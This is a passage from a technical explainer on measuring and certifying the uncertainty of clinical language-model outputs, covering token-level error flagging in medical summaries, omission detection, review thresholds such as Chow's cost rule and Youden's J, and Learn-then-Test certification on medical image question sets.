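Token probabilities barely respond to missing facts, so they were high early in the conversation and the agent stopped before it had learned enough. But the result also depends on the threshold. Token probabilities tend to be high in general, and a stricter threshold would have made the agent ask more questions. The test doesn't show how accurate the agent would have been with each of the four scores if it had asked the same number of questions every time.

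In another test, the researchers repeated one or two exchanges from the conversation in different words, and token probabilities stayed relatively stable. The average score varied by about 2.6% with the arithmetic mean, 2.3% with MedConf and 11.7% with stated confidence. A score should be stable when the added text contains nothing new, but a score that hardly changes even after a decisive biopsy result would also do well on this test.

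MedConf requires a search and several further model calls for each diagnosis, so it takes more compute than using token probabilities. It also relies on the model to judge the evidence correctly. If the model overlooks a symptom or marks a missing one as supported, the score will contain the same mistake.

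## Marking doubtful passages instead of scoring the whole document

One score can represent a diagnosis of a few words, which makes a single statement, but a discharge summary makes dozens. A clinician who sees a low score for the whole summary still has to find the passage that caused it. Often the score won't be low, because one doubtful number in the text has little effect on an average over hundreds of routine tokens.

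Errors in real summaries can be almost that sparse. *Reverse Probing* (Xiao, Soni and Wang, 2026) used 100 patient summaries that a language model had written from hospital records. Medical experts had marked an average of 1.14 unsupported passages per summary, covering about 2% of the tokens.

Rejecting a whole summary because of one doubtful sentence also discards the sound ones. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compared this approach with flagging individual sentences, using a language model to check each summary sentence against its source. Under the same limit on missed errors, rejecting whole summaries discarded 28% to 84% of them, many of which had no unsupported sentences. Flagging marked 8% to 24% of sentences and kept the drafts.

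### UltraReporter highlights improbable tokens

*UltraReporter for transforming spoken diagnostic cues into structured ultrasound reports* applies token probabilities to passages most directly. During the scan, the physician calls out findings such as "liver cyst, 1.2 by 1.1". Speech recognition turns them into text, and an 8-billion-parameter model expands the text into a full report. In the training data, cues average 31 Chinese characters and reports average 283, so most of a report is wording the physician never spoke.

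As the model writes, the software compares token probabilities with a threshold and highlights doubtful measurements, locations and findings in colour for the physician to verify. One improbable token appears to be enough to flag a segment, which suits numbers and dates. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) gives the example "born in 2002", where only the last token may be wrong. The paper's detector therefore scores each name or date by the token that seems most likely to be wrong, not by an average across its tokens.

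The paper's main text calls UltraReporter's threshold "strict" but doesn't give its value or explain how the researchers chose it. By contrast, they tested several cut-offs for the quality filter on their training data and reported the best one.

The main text also gives no results for UltraReporter's highlighting, such as how many errors the flags caught or how many correct passages they marked. The reader studies assessed the reports themselves, not whether the flags found the bad passages. In 50 blinded comparisons, for example, specialists rated the generated report and the physician's original as equally good in 72% of cases, preferred the generated one in 12% and preferred the original in 16%.

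One of the paper's examples suggests that highlighting could miss a misplaced measurement. A physician dictates that the gallbladder is enlarged, mentions gallstones, and then says "size 8.6 x 4.6". The measurement belongs to the gallbladder, but the researchers warn that a model without their final stage of training might attach it to the stones. Because the model would copy the digits from the dictation, it could give them a high probability in either place. Any low probability would be on the earlier word that determines what the sentence describes, so the misplaced measurement might not be highlighted.

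### Reverse Probing compares the text with the record

Xiao and colleagues tested whether the patient's record makes each word of a summary more probable. They run a finished summary through an open-weight model, which reads the text so far and gives a probability to the next token that the summary actually contains. They do this once with the hospital course, the doctors' account of the admission, in the prompt and once without it. If token i has probability pᵢ with the record and qᵢ without it, the difference is

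PMIᵢ = ln pᵢ − ln qᵢ

This is pointwise mutual information again, the comparison that the diagnosis benchmark used, but calculated for each token. Suppose a record mentions artificial tears and apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots, but not aspirin. With invented probabilities, three tokens in the summary might look like this:

| Token | Without the record | With the record | PMI | Supported? |
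|---|---|---|---|---|
| apixaban | 0.02 | 0.90 | 3.81 | Yes |
| aspirin | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0 | No |
| tears (after "artificial") | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.02 | Yes |

"Aspirin" is predictable because summaries for similar patients often mention it, but this patient's record does not raise its probability. Xiao and colleagues call such a token "fluent, but not grounded". It would pass a threshold of 0.50 on plain probability.

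Relying on PMI alone would still lead to mistakes. "Tears" is supported, but its PMI is low because the word was already so predictable after "artificial" that the record could hardly raise its probability. The record can also make a false statement more probable. If the doctors stopped a patient's metoprolol, its name is in the record, so "metoprolol" could have a high PMI in a summary that tells the patient to continue it.

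Xiao and colleagues therefore combine many features, up to 454 for the smaller models and 886 for the largest. These include each token's probability and entropy, how both change when the record is removed, the average probability of neighbouring tokens, and how much of the model's attention goes to the record. Other features describe the model's internal states and nearby medical terms. A classifier then learns which combinations are associated with unsupported text. The researchers tried logistic regression and two more complex classifiers built from decision trees, XGBoost and CatBoost.

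The labels came from two medical experts, who marked unsupported facts in the 100 model-written summaries and in another 100 written by doctors. Such labels can be as short as one word. Under the guidelines in *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization* (2026), annotators mark the smallest span they would have to replace. If a summary says "we transitioned you to oral oxycodone" and the record has no such change, they mark "transitioned you to oral oxycodone". If the record mentions a change to a different oral drug, they mark only "oxycodone".

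An unsupported fact may still be true. The doctors' summaries averaged 2.86 unsupported passages, more than twice as many as the model's, perhaps because the doctors knew things that the hospital course left out.

The table gives results for BioMistral-7B, a small medical model. AUROC measures how well a method ranks unsupported tokens as more uncertain than supported ones. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, is roughly the share of flagged tokens that are unsupported, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. It is more informative than AUROC when errors are rare.

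| Method | AUROC, doctors' summaries | AUPRC, doctors' summaries | AUROC, model's summaries | AUPRC, model's summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 0.50 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Token entropy | 0.43 | 0.07 | 0.44 | 0.04 |
| Entropy over a window of tokens | 0.51 | 0.09 | 0.59 | 0.07 |
| Reverse Probing, logistic regression | 0.85 | 0.36 | 0.81 | 0.16 |
| Reverse Probing, XGBoost | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.88 | 0.23 |

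The researchers did not test plain token probability on its own. The closest comparison is token entropy, which had an AUROC below chance on both sets. Reverse Probing did far better, but it was trained on expert labels for the same kind of summary, while token entropy used no labels. Some of the gain therefore comes from that training rather than from comparing the two passes.

The results for model-written summaries are also weaker than an AUROC of 0.88 makes them look. XGBoost's F1 score, which combines precision with the share of unsupported tokens caught, was 0.31. A detector would get that score if it caught 31% of the unsupported tokens and 69% of its flags were false. Each test used 20 summaries, which would contain only about 23 unsupported passages at the average rate. With Llama 3.1 70B, the advantage over the best existing method nearly disappeared (an AUPRC of 0.19 against 0.18).

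The most consistently useful feature was the change in "energy" when the record was removed. Energy is calculated from the raw logits:

E = −ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same amount to every logit changes the energy E but not the probabilities, because softmax cancels it out. Energy therefore can't be calculated from log-probabilities, and a hospital would need a model whose logits it can read. The average probability of nearby tokens came second. Unsupported text usually runs over several tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found a median of five in general-domain text, with only 10.5% of unsupported passages limited to one token. A wrong dose may be a single token, in which case the probabilities of nearby tokens would be misleading.

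Reverse Probing processed 100 summaries in under 20 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with seven to eight hours for methods that sample repeatedly. It also works on text from any source, including text written by doctors, so a hospital could use an open-weight model to check the output of a commercial model that returns no log-probabilities. The features would then reflect how predictable the text is to the open-weight model, which may differ from the commercial model's own uncertainty.

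### Scoring one claim at a time

A token is often too small to be true or false, and a whole document is too large. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), a survey of uncertainty methods, places claim-level scoring between token-level and document-level scoring. The best-known version is claim conditioned probability (CCP), which Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification*.

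A language model first splits the text into short claims and matches each claim to the words it came from. The software then scores each of those words against the writing model's most probable alternatives, usually ten, as in the earlier example of "severe" and "mild". It ignores alternatives that introduce a different kind of information, because a model can divide its probability between stating a dose and stating a duration without being uncertain about either.

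Suppose the text is "Take apixaban 5 mg twice daily". The numbers below are invented, and BID is a common abbreviation for "twice daily".

| Word written | Same meaning | Contradicting | Different information | Plain probability | CCP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (0.55) | 2.5 (0.40) | tablets (0.05) | 0.55 | 0.55/0.95 = 0.58 |
| twice | twice (0.50), BID (0.40) | once (0.02) | with (0.08) | 0.50 | 0.90/0.92 = 0.98 |

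Plain probability makes the frequency look slightly more doubtful than the dose. Claim Conditioned Probability (CCP) keeps the doubt about the dose and removes nearly all the doubt about wording. It treats function words such as "the" as certain, multiplies the values for all the words in a claim, and highlights the claim if the product falls below a threshold set using separate labelled examples.

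Fadeeva and colleagues tested CCP on biographies of famous people generated by language models. Using 100 claims from Vicuna 13B, an older open model, which people had checked against Wikipedia, they found an AUROC of 0.78 for CCP, compared with 0.67 for the plain product of the probabilities and 0.65 for perplexity. With automatic labels, CCP's advantage was smaller, and its AUROC for GPT-3.5 was only 0.58. Multiplying the CCP values worked slightly better than taking their geometric mean, perhaps because claims are short enough that length matters less.

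Comparing alternatives can be slow. *Kernel Token Contradiction* (Dentan, Canesse and colleagues, 2026) replaced the second model with word statistics from Wikipedia. When a model splits its probability between "699" and "499" in a price, the two tokens usually have similar neighbours in ordinary text, which suggests that they are competing facts. "An" and "the" have different neighbours, so a split between them counts for less. The method added 5.6% to generation time, compared with 46% for the CCP settings that performed about as well.

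Across 16 models and four languages, CCP was still the best overall at telling false claims from true ones, but the new method was more precise at strict thresholds. Where each method caught at most 20% of the false claims, an average of 22% of the new method's flags were false alarms, compared with 31% for CCP.

Neither paper tested medical text. The benchmark of free-text diagnoses described earlier included CCP, and on one of its three datasets CCP followed accuracy more closely than the other token-based scores did. But a diagnosis is a single short claim, so that result doesn't show whether CCP would find a wrong dose in a discharge summary.

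### Omissions and confident errors

Fadeeva and colleagues deliberately ignore the model's uncertainty about which claim to write next, because leaving out a fact doesn't make a biography false. But omitting a penicillin allergy could be the most dangerous error in a discharge summary, and the missing text has no tokens to score or highlight.

Token probabilities may contain a faint trace of an omission. If a model wrote "Allergies: latex." but gave a comma a probability of 0.30 where it put the full stop, another allergy might have come next. But the comma doesn't identify the missing allergy, and many sentences with nothing missing could also have continued with a comma.

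Omissions are common, although estimates vary with the counting method. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *One note in three*, audited 565 notes from three commercial AI scribes, which write clinical notes from recorded consultations. Omissions made up 23.1% of the errors and appeared in 15.4% of the notes. The paper cites other audits in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors.

Asking another language model to find omissions doesn't work well either. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), the same team built pairs of notes that differed by a single error and tested eight ways of asking a model to review them. When the error was added or altered text, the model scored the flawed note below the correct one in 79% to 94% of pairs. When the error was an omission, it did so in 50% to 63% of pairs, where chance is 50%.

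Detection improved when the model first listed the facts in the consultation transcript and then looked for each one in the note. One version detected 24.6% of the notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%, and another detected 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. This method starts from the transcript, whereas token probabilities cover only the words already in the note.

Bedi and colleagues also check the source separately, flagging important sentences that seem to be missing from the summary. This caught about 90% of the omissions that GPT-5 had labelled. For long hospital records, however, the software had to flag at least 62% of the source sentences, or about 71 per document in one dataset, so a clinician checking the flags would be rereading most of the record.

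Highlighting only improbable tokens also misses errors that a model writes with high probability. Two of the three scribes that Fox and colleagues audited wrote physical examination findings into notes of telephone consultations, where no examination could have taken place. Normal findings are stock phrases, so once a model has written "Abdomen soft", it may give "non-tender" a probability close to 1, and the phrase wouldn't be highlighted. Reverse Probing has a better chance of catching this kind of error, because the transcript wouldn't make the phrase more probable.

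### Errors caught, false flags and reading time

A token-level AUROC is a poor guide to a clinician's workload. If 8 tokens in a 400-token summary are unsupported, a detector that flags 80% of them and 10% of the others will flag about 6 unsupported tokens and 39 supported ones. Counting tokens also gives a wrong eight-token phrase eight times the weight of a wrong one-token dose. It is more useful to count each error once and report the numbers of caught errors and false flags per document.

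We estimated both from the results of Bedi and colleagues, who flagged whole sentences using a language model's judgement instead of token probabilities.

| Type of text | Unsupported sentences per document | Caught | False flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from doctor-patient conversations | 1.2 | 1.0 | 2.7 |
| Summaries of a hospital stay | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Summaries of chest X-ray findings | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
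| Discharge summaries from several notes | 3.0 | 2.9 | 5.2 |

For each error the flags catch, a clinician would check roughly two to three correct sentences. That may be acceptable in a short note, but the added time depends on how long each check takes. These figures also rely on GPT-5's labels. On 46 documents that clinicians labelled, the flags caught 88% of the unsupported sentences.

Reading time should cover the whole review, including the unflagged text and any search through the record. In a small trial by Bedi and colleagues, three clinicians completed 75 reviews, which took an average of 11.3 minutes with flags and 11.4 without. With flags, the share of omissions that either the clinician or the software pointed out rose from 50% to 79%. The share that clinicians pointed out themselves rose from 50% to 60%, a difference that could be due to chance.

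Clinicians can also leave a flagged error uncorrected. In the same trial, they edited flagged and unflagged unsupported sentences at similar rates. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) found a similar pattern among programmers using AI-written code, who kept 73.9% of the improbable tokens when these were highlighted and 76.8% of the same tokens when they weren't. Highlights from a model trained to predict which tokens programmers would edit had a much larger effect, lowering the share kept from 53.5% to 35.3%. A trial of UltraReporter's highlights would therefore need to count the errors remaining in signed reports with and without the highlights.

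## How the review threshold is chosen and certified

Someone has to decide how low the score must be before software highlights a passage or defers a whole case. A hospital can choose this threshold in several ways, which can give very different results even with the same model and the same score. It can also test whether a threshold keeps errors below a stated limit, but it needs labelled cases from its own patients to do so.

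### Five rules applied to the same outputs

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs and its score is perfectly calibrated. With invented numbers, the outputs might fall into four groups:

| Score | Outputs | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 600 | 6 |
| 0.95 | 200 | 10 |
| 0.85 | 100 | 15 |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 |

Overall, 71 outputs are wrong. Five common rules would treat them as follows:

| Rule | What the hospital supplies | What the rule assumes | Accepted | Errors accepted |
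|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cut of 0.80 | Nothing | 0.80 means the same for every model and task | 900 | 31 |
| Youden's J | Labelled cases | An error matters more when errors are rare | 800 | 16 |
| Retained accuracy of 95% | Labelled cases and a target | Only the average error rate matters | 940 | 47 |
| At most 200 reviews | Recent scores and a review capacity | The resulting error rate is acceptable | 800 | 16 |
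| An error costs 50 reviews | Labelled cases and a cost ratio | The score is the chance of being right | 600 | 6 |

A fixed threshold is the easiest to set, but the same value can mean different things for different models. In *Adapt or Calibrate?*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested a threshold of 0.8 on two probes, small networks trained to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer is right. The models answered questions about medical images. The threshold accepted at least some answers in 28 combinations of probe, model and dataset. In 12 of them, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong, and in the worst case 72% were. They did not test this threshold on the generation-confidence score, whose values also shift with the prompt, the template and the length of the output.

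Youden's J, the rule from the licensing exam, is the share of correct outputs accepted minus the share of wrong outputs accepted. Accepting another group of outputs raises J only if the group's error rate is below the model's overall error rate, so with a calibrated score, the threshold that maximizes J is the model's overall accuracy. In the example, that accuracy is 0.929, so the rule accepts the outputs scored 0.95 and defers those scored 0.85.

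Smits (2010) shows in *A note on Youden's J and its cost ratio* that Youden's J has a hidden cost ratio that depends on how common the condition is. In routing, the condition is a wrong output. If 7.1% of outputs are wrong, using J to set the threshold weights one accepted error the same as about 13 unnecessary reviews. The ratio is about 2 if 30% are wrong and 49 if 2% are wrong. But the harm an unchecked error does to a patient doesn't depend on how common errors are. Smits makes the same point about lung cancer, where an oncologist would hardly judge a missed case differently in men and women just because the disease is more common in men. Smits accepts that J can suit some screening programmes but advises against using it by default.

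A target for retained accuracy is easy to explain to clinicians, but it's an average, so many safe outputs can offset a few risky ones. In the example, the hospital could accept every output scored 0.85 or higher, plus 40 of the outputs scored 0.60, and still meet the target, even though each of those 40 has a 40% chance of being wrong. In practice, a hospital would probably defer all the outputs scored 0.60 and accept 900 outputs.

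A limit on reviews suits a hospital that can't put a price on a review but knows how many its clinicians can do. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes this situation. If clinicians can review 20% of outputs, the threshold is the score that 20% of recent outputs fall below. The number of reviews will still vary from day to day. With 100 independent cases a day, it would usually be between 12 and 28. The hospital doesn't need labelled cases to set this threshold, but it does need them to find out how many errors the system accepts.

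Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, proved that the best rule has the same form for a target error rate, a target coverage or a cost ratio. The system accepts the outputs with the lowest chance of error, up to a cut, and only the cut differs. If many outputs tie at the cut, the best rule may accept some of them at random, as with the 40 outputs above. For a target error rate or a target coverage, a score only has to rank outputs correctly, but the cost rule also requires the chance of error itself.

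### Weighing an error against a review

The engineer C. K. Chow published the cost rule in its classic form in 1970. Let p be the chance that an output is correct, E the cost of an unchecked error and R the cost of a review. Accepting the output has an expected cost of (1 − p)E. If a review always catches an error, deferring costs R. The system should therefore defer when

(1 − p)E > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/E

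If an error is weighted as heavily as 50 reviews, the review threshold is 1 − 1/50, or 0.98. With a weight of 10 reviews it would be 0.90, and with 500 it would be 0.998.

Clinicians miss some errors, which makes a review less valuable. If they catch a share d of the errors they see, deferring costs R plus the expected cost of the errors that remain, (1 − p)(1 − d)E. The system should then defer when

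(1 − p)dE > R, which is the same as p < 1 − R/(dE)

If clinicians catch 60% of errors and an error still counts as much as 50 reviews, the threshold falls to 1 − 1/30, or about 0.967. Reviewers can also change correct outputs to wrong ones. If they did this to 1% of the correct outputs they reviewed, the threshold would fall further, to about 0.951.

E is the hardest number to supply because errors differ in their consequences. Mistaking one viral infection for another may do no harm, while a missed heart attack can be fatal. A hospital could use different cost ratios for different kinds of output, but each would then need its own threshold. Smits suggests that an exact ratio isn't necessary and that judging which error is more important to avoid can be enough. For routing, it would help to check how much the number of deferred cases changes across a range of plausible ratios.

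### Mapping the score to observed correctness

The cost rule uses the probability that an output is correct. A generation-confidence score of 0.98 is not a 98% chance of being correct, so the thresholds of 0.90 and 0.98 that Zhang and colleagues applied to their diagnostic agent's raw scores don't imply a particular cost ratio. To use the cost rule, a hospital first has to estimate from labelled cases how often outputs with a given raw score are correct.

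Platt scaling does this with an S-shaped curve:

chance correct = 1 / (1 + exp[−(as + b)])

where s is the raw score and the software chooses a and b to fit the labelled cases. Suppose it finds a = 20 and b = −15. A raw score of 0.80 then means a 73% chance of being right, and 0.90 means 95%. The cut of 0.98 becomes a threshold of 0.945 on the raw score, and the cut of 0.967 becomes 0.918.

Isotonic regression requires only that the estimated chance of being right never falls as the score rises. If outputs scored around 0.93 were right 92% of the time and an equal number scored around 0.96 were right 88% of the time, it would merge the two groups and give both 90%. The method can follow an unusual pattern that Platt scaling would miss, but with few labelled cases it may also follow random variation. Merging also gives every output in a group the same estimate, so the system can no longer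 rank them.

Both methods need many labelled outputs to be precise when accuracy is high. If 4 of 200 labelled outputs near the threshold are wrong, the observed accuracy is 98%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 95% to 99.5%. If the hospital considers one error as bad as 50 reviews, it should send those outputs to clinicians if the true accuracy is 95%, but accept them without review if it is 99.5%.

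*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) objects that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the rule can be applied without them. If the threshold is 0.8, for example, true probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. For routing, errors in the mapping therefore matter mainly near the threshold.

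Rescaling makes the score easier to interpret but doesn't help find more errors. Platt scaling with a positive a keeps the outputs in the same order, and so does isotonic regression, except that it can create ties. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found the same limit with temperature scaling, which divides a model's logits by one fitted number. On a set of everyday photographs, temperature scaling greatly improved calibration but did not bring the classifier closer to accepting the ideal set of answers.

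### Learn-then-Test

A threshold that looks good on labelled cases may have been lucky. If a hospital tries 100 thresholds and keeps the loosest one with an observed error rate below 5%, that threshold will often do worse on new patients. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat the choice as a series of hypothesis tests. Their method works with any model and any score:

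1. The hospital chooses a tolerance α, the highest acceptable error rate among accepted outputs. It also chooses δ, the highest acceptable chance of certifying a threshold that exceeds the tolerance.
2. It lists the candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. It runs the model on labelled cases that represent the patients it will serve.
4. For each threshold, it counts the accepted outputs, n, and the wrong ones among them, k. It then calculates how likely k or fewer errors would be if the true error rate were α.
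5. It certifies the thresholds for which that probability is low enough, after allowing for the number of thresholds it tried.
6. It uses the certified threshold that accepts the most outputs. If no threshold passes, it defers everything.

The probability in the fourth step is a p-value, and for outputs that are either right or wrong it comes from the binomial distribution:

p-value = Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) αⁱ (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ

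where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i outputs from n. The simplest case is a single threshold with no errors among the accepted outputs. The p-value is then (1 − α)ⁿ. To certify an error rate of at most 5% with 95% confidence, the hospital needs

0.95ⁿ ≤ 0.05

which first holds at n = 59. With 58 accepted outputs, a threshold with a true error rate of 5% would still have a chance slightly above 5% of showing no errors.

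If the hospital tries 100 thresholds, one with too high an error rate is more likely to pass by luck. The Bonferroni correction divides δ by the number of thresholds, so each p-value must be at most 0.05/100, or 0.0005. The hospital now needs at least 149 accepted outputs without an error. The table gives the minimum for other tolerances, with 95% confidence and no errors.

| Highest error rate certified | One threshold | 100 thresholds |
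|---|---|---|
| 20% | 14 | 35 |
| 10% | 29 | 73 |
| 5% | 59 | 149 |
| 1% | 299 | 757 |

The table counts only accepted outputs, so the hospital has to label more cases than the table lists. If a threshold accepts 40% of outputs, getting 149 accepted outputs requires about 373 labelled cases. The calculation behind the table also gives the minimum of 19 documents that Bedi and colleagues needed to certify their check for omissions at a tolerance of 15%.

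A good threshold can easily fail with so few cases. If the true error rate among accepted outputs is 2%, below the 5% limit, the chance of seeing no errors is about 30% with 59 accepted outputs and only 5% with 149. With more cases, a threshold can pass despite some errors. When only one threshold is tested, it can pass with one error in 93 accepted outputs or five in 208. With 208, a threshold with a 2% error rate has about a three in four chance of passing.

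The Bonferroni correction is stricter than necessary because neighbouring thresholds accept mostly the same outputs. Angelopoulos and colleagues also describe fixed-sequence testing, in which the hospital tests the strictest threshold first, moves to looser ones in a set order and stops at the first failure. Each test can use the full δ, so 59 error-free outputs are enough again. But if the strictest threshold accepts only 40 outputs, it can't pass and testing ends there. To avoid this, the hospital can start from several thresholds and divide δ among them. With five starting points and a 5% tolerance, the minimum would rise to 90 error-free outputs.

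The number of outputs needed for certification also depends on the statistical bound. Hoeffding's inequality is a simpler bound that covers any outcome between 0 and 1. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (Kotte, 2026) uses a form that adds √[ln(2/δ)/(2n)] to the observed error rate. With this form, certifying a 5% error rate would take 738 error-free outputs instead of 59. Kotte tested 716 combinations of model, dataset, score and tolerance, and certified 51 with this bound and 80 with a more efficient method. In the main test, no certified threshold exceeded its tolerance on new data.

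Some targets are out of reach however many labels a hospital collects, unless it defers a large share of its cases. The limit on retained accuracy for rare diseases implies a minimum share, which Kotte states as a formula. If a model's overall error rate is μ and the tolerance is α, the share deferred must be at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

If a model is wrong 30% of the time, keeping the error rate among unreviewed outputs to 5% requires deferring at least 26% of outputs to clinicians. A hospital can estimate this minimum from a small labelled sample before it tries to certify a threshold.

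### How much the score certified on medical images

Khanmohammadi and colleagues applied Learn-then-Test to nine confidence scores, including the generation-confidence score. They call that score mean token log-likelihood, but their formula exponentiates the mean, so it gives the geometric mean of the token probabilities. They tested five open-weight models, each of which wrote short answers to questions about images. The models whose names give a size had 8 to 27 billion parameters.

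The questions came from three collections. SLAKE has 2,094 questions about CT, MRI and X-ray images, GMAI-MMBench has 21,748 multiple-choice questions from many specialties, and PATH-VQA has 6,111 questions about pathology images. The researchers used half of each collection to certify thresholds and the other half to test them. They tried 100 thresholds at 95% confidence, with a Bonferroni correction. The table shows how many answers could be certified for acceptance using the generation-confidence score when all five models shared one threshold and up to 20% of accepted answers were allowed to be wrong.

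| Collection | Average accuracy | AUROC | Answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 60.9% | 0.66 | 11.5% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 47.2% | 0.63 | 7.1% |
| PATH-VQA | 39.5% | 0.65 | 0% |

On SLAKE, 11.5% was the best result of any score, tied with mean token entropy, but it was far below the roughly 76% of answers that a perfect confidence score could have accepted at this tolerance, by Kotte's formula. The AUROC was almost the same on PATH-VQA, where the score certified nothing. The models were much less accurate there, and AUROC doesn't show whether the most confident answers are accurate enough to accept.

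Sharing a threshold explains much of the poor result, because the models' accuracy on SLAKE ranged from 47.5% to 72.3%. A hospital would normally deploy one model and certify it alone. For single models, the researchers report four scores, which don't include the generation-confidence score. Mean token entropy is the closest substitute. The others are two trained probes and P(True), the probability a model gives to "yes" when asked whether its own answer is correct. These are the SLAKE results at a 20% tolerance:

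| Model | Accuracy | Accepted, best of the four scores | Accepted, mean token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-14B | 72.3% | 47.8% (P(True)) | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.4% | 54.6% (trained probe) | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 64.6% | 50.7% (trained probe) | 24.4% |
| DeepSeek-VL2 | 51.8% | 5.0% (trained probe) | 0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-13B | 47.5% | 0% | 0% |

Three models could therefore have about half their answers accepted without review if one wrong answer in five were tolerable, which it rarely would be in medicine. At a 10% tolerance, no shared threshold was certified for any score on any collection, although 26.5% of InternVL's SLAKE answers were still certified using mean token entropy. At 5%, nothing was certified for any score, model or collection.

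Certification made the thresholds more reliable. For comparison, the researchers also chose the loosest threshold with an observed error rate of at most 20%, without a statistical bound. On new questions, these uncertified thresholds exceeded 20% error in 14 of 36 tests. Certified thresholds did so in 1 of 20 tests, where the error rate was 20.9%. Among the uncertified thresholds, one of the seven based on mean token entropy exceeded the limit, compared with eight of the thirteen based on a trained probe called BICR.

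Failures were more common with fewer labels. In a further test of the two probes, across all sample sizes, uncertified thresholds exceeded 20% error in 409 of 778 cases and certified ones in 1 of 210. A rule that picks the loosest threshold just inside the error limit leaves no margin, so about half of the thresholds it picks may end up exceeding that limit.

The guarantee also depends on counting independent cases. Five models tend to get the same questions wrong, so their answers to one question aren't five independent pieces of evidence. When Khanmohammadi and colleagues treated them as independent, BICR appeared to certify 26.9% of SLAKE answers instead of 6.0%, and the error rate averaged over questions was 20.9%, above the limit. SLAKE also has nearly 12 questions per image. When the researchers counted images instead of questions, only scores they had first trained on medical questions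 could certify any SLAKE answers. For a hospital, 59 notes from 20 patients are likewise weaker evidence than 59 notes from 59 patients.

These certificates counted all errors equally, whether a model misread the type of scan or missed an abnormality. In a separate analysis, the researchers sorted the questions into three levels of possible harm, which a language model drafted and no clinician validated. High-harm questions made up 14.9% of SLAKE answers but 7.0% of those that the generation-confidence score would accept at a 20% error rate. When the researchers weighted the most harmful errors nine times as heavily as the least harmful, the share of the workload that the score could accept fell from 25.1% to 12.1%. Both figures assume the best possible threshold, chosen with the correct answers already known, so a certified threshold would accept less.

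### Spending labels on a trained probe

A hospital can use labelled cases to set a threshold for an existing score, or use some of them to train a better score. BICR, for example, learns to predict whether a model's answer is correct by comparing the model's internal state when it is given the real image with its state when it is given a blank one. Khanmohammadi and colleagues first trained BICR on questions about everyday photographs. They then retrained it on medical questions, using half the available labels for training and half to certify the threshold.

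With 1,000 labelled SLAKE questions and one threshold for all five models, retraining the probe raised the share of accepted answers from 6.8% to 37.6%. The best score without retraining, mean token entropy, reached 11.3%. On PATH-VQA, no answers could be certified using existing scores, but 11.4% could be certified using the retrained probe and 2,500 labels. With 250 labels or fewer, no shared threshold passed certification on any dataset.

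Retraining the probe can also waste labels. With 500 labelled SLAKE questions, 48.7% of Qwen3-VL-8B's answers could be accepted when all the labels were used to set the threshold for the existing probe, compared with 5.1% when half were used for retraining. The existing probe already worked well for this model, and the remaining 250 questions were too few to certify the new one reliably. Both approaches use the same labelled cases, so a hospital could compare them, ideally on a separate test set.

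Platt scaling is a simpler way to use the same labels when several models share a threshold. It puts their scores on a common scale, and on SLAKE it raised BICR's accepted share from 6.8% to 15.0%. It can't help a single model, because it doesn't change the order of that model's answers.

Some of what a probe learns has little to do with the image. A simple classifier given only the question and its category learned which kinds of question the models usually get right. Its AUROC on SLAKE was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for BICR before retraining and 0.84 after. But the classifier certified only 13.3% of answers, so retraining BICR added information that the question and its category didn't provide.

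Another test replaced each image with unrelated photographs to find answers that stayed the same. Those answers were slightly less accurate than the rest, but neither BICR nor the other trained probes gave them significantly lower scores. The generation-confidence score was 5.6 percentage points higher for them than for the rest. An answer may therefore receive a high score even if the model would have given it for almost any image.

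A trained probe needs access to the model's internal state, so it can only be used with open-weight models. The generation-confidence score is still simpler to start with, but its advantage is smaller if a hospital has already labelled a thousand cases to certify a threshold.

### When a certificate lapses

A certificate holds only while new cases resemble the labelled ones. Khanmohammadi and colleagues say that a new scanner, a different mix of cases or a change in question style is a reason to label new cases and certify again. A new model version, prompt or sampling setting is also a reason to certify again.

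A change in the mix of patients can invalidate a certificate even if the model's performance on each disease stays the same. Suppose 90% of accepted diagnoses are common diseases, with a 2% error rate, and 10% are rare ones, with a 20% error rate. The overall error rate is 3.8%. If rare diseases rise to 30% of accepted cases, the overall error rate rises to 7.4%. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) found a similar effect when models made accept-or-reject decisions. For one medical model, the certified limit on disagreement was 5%, but the actual rate was 9.5% when half of the cases called for rejection.

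Certifying each class of decision separately kept disagreement below the limit in that test. This method requires enough labelled cases in every class, and it works only if the distribution of scores within each class stays the same. A hospital that certified rare diseases separately would probably have too few labelled cases for any threshold to pass, so it would send all rare-disease cases to clinicians.

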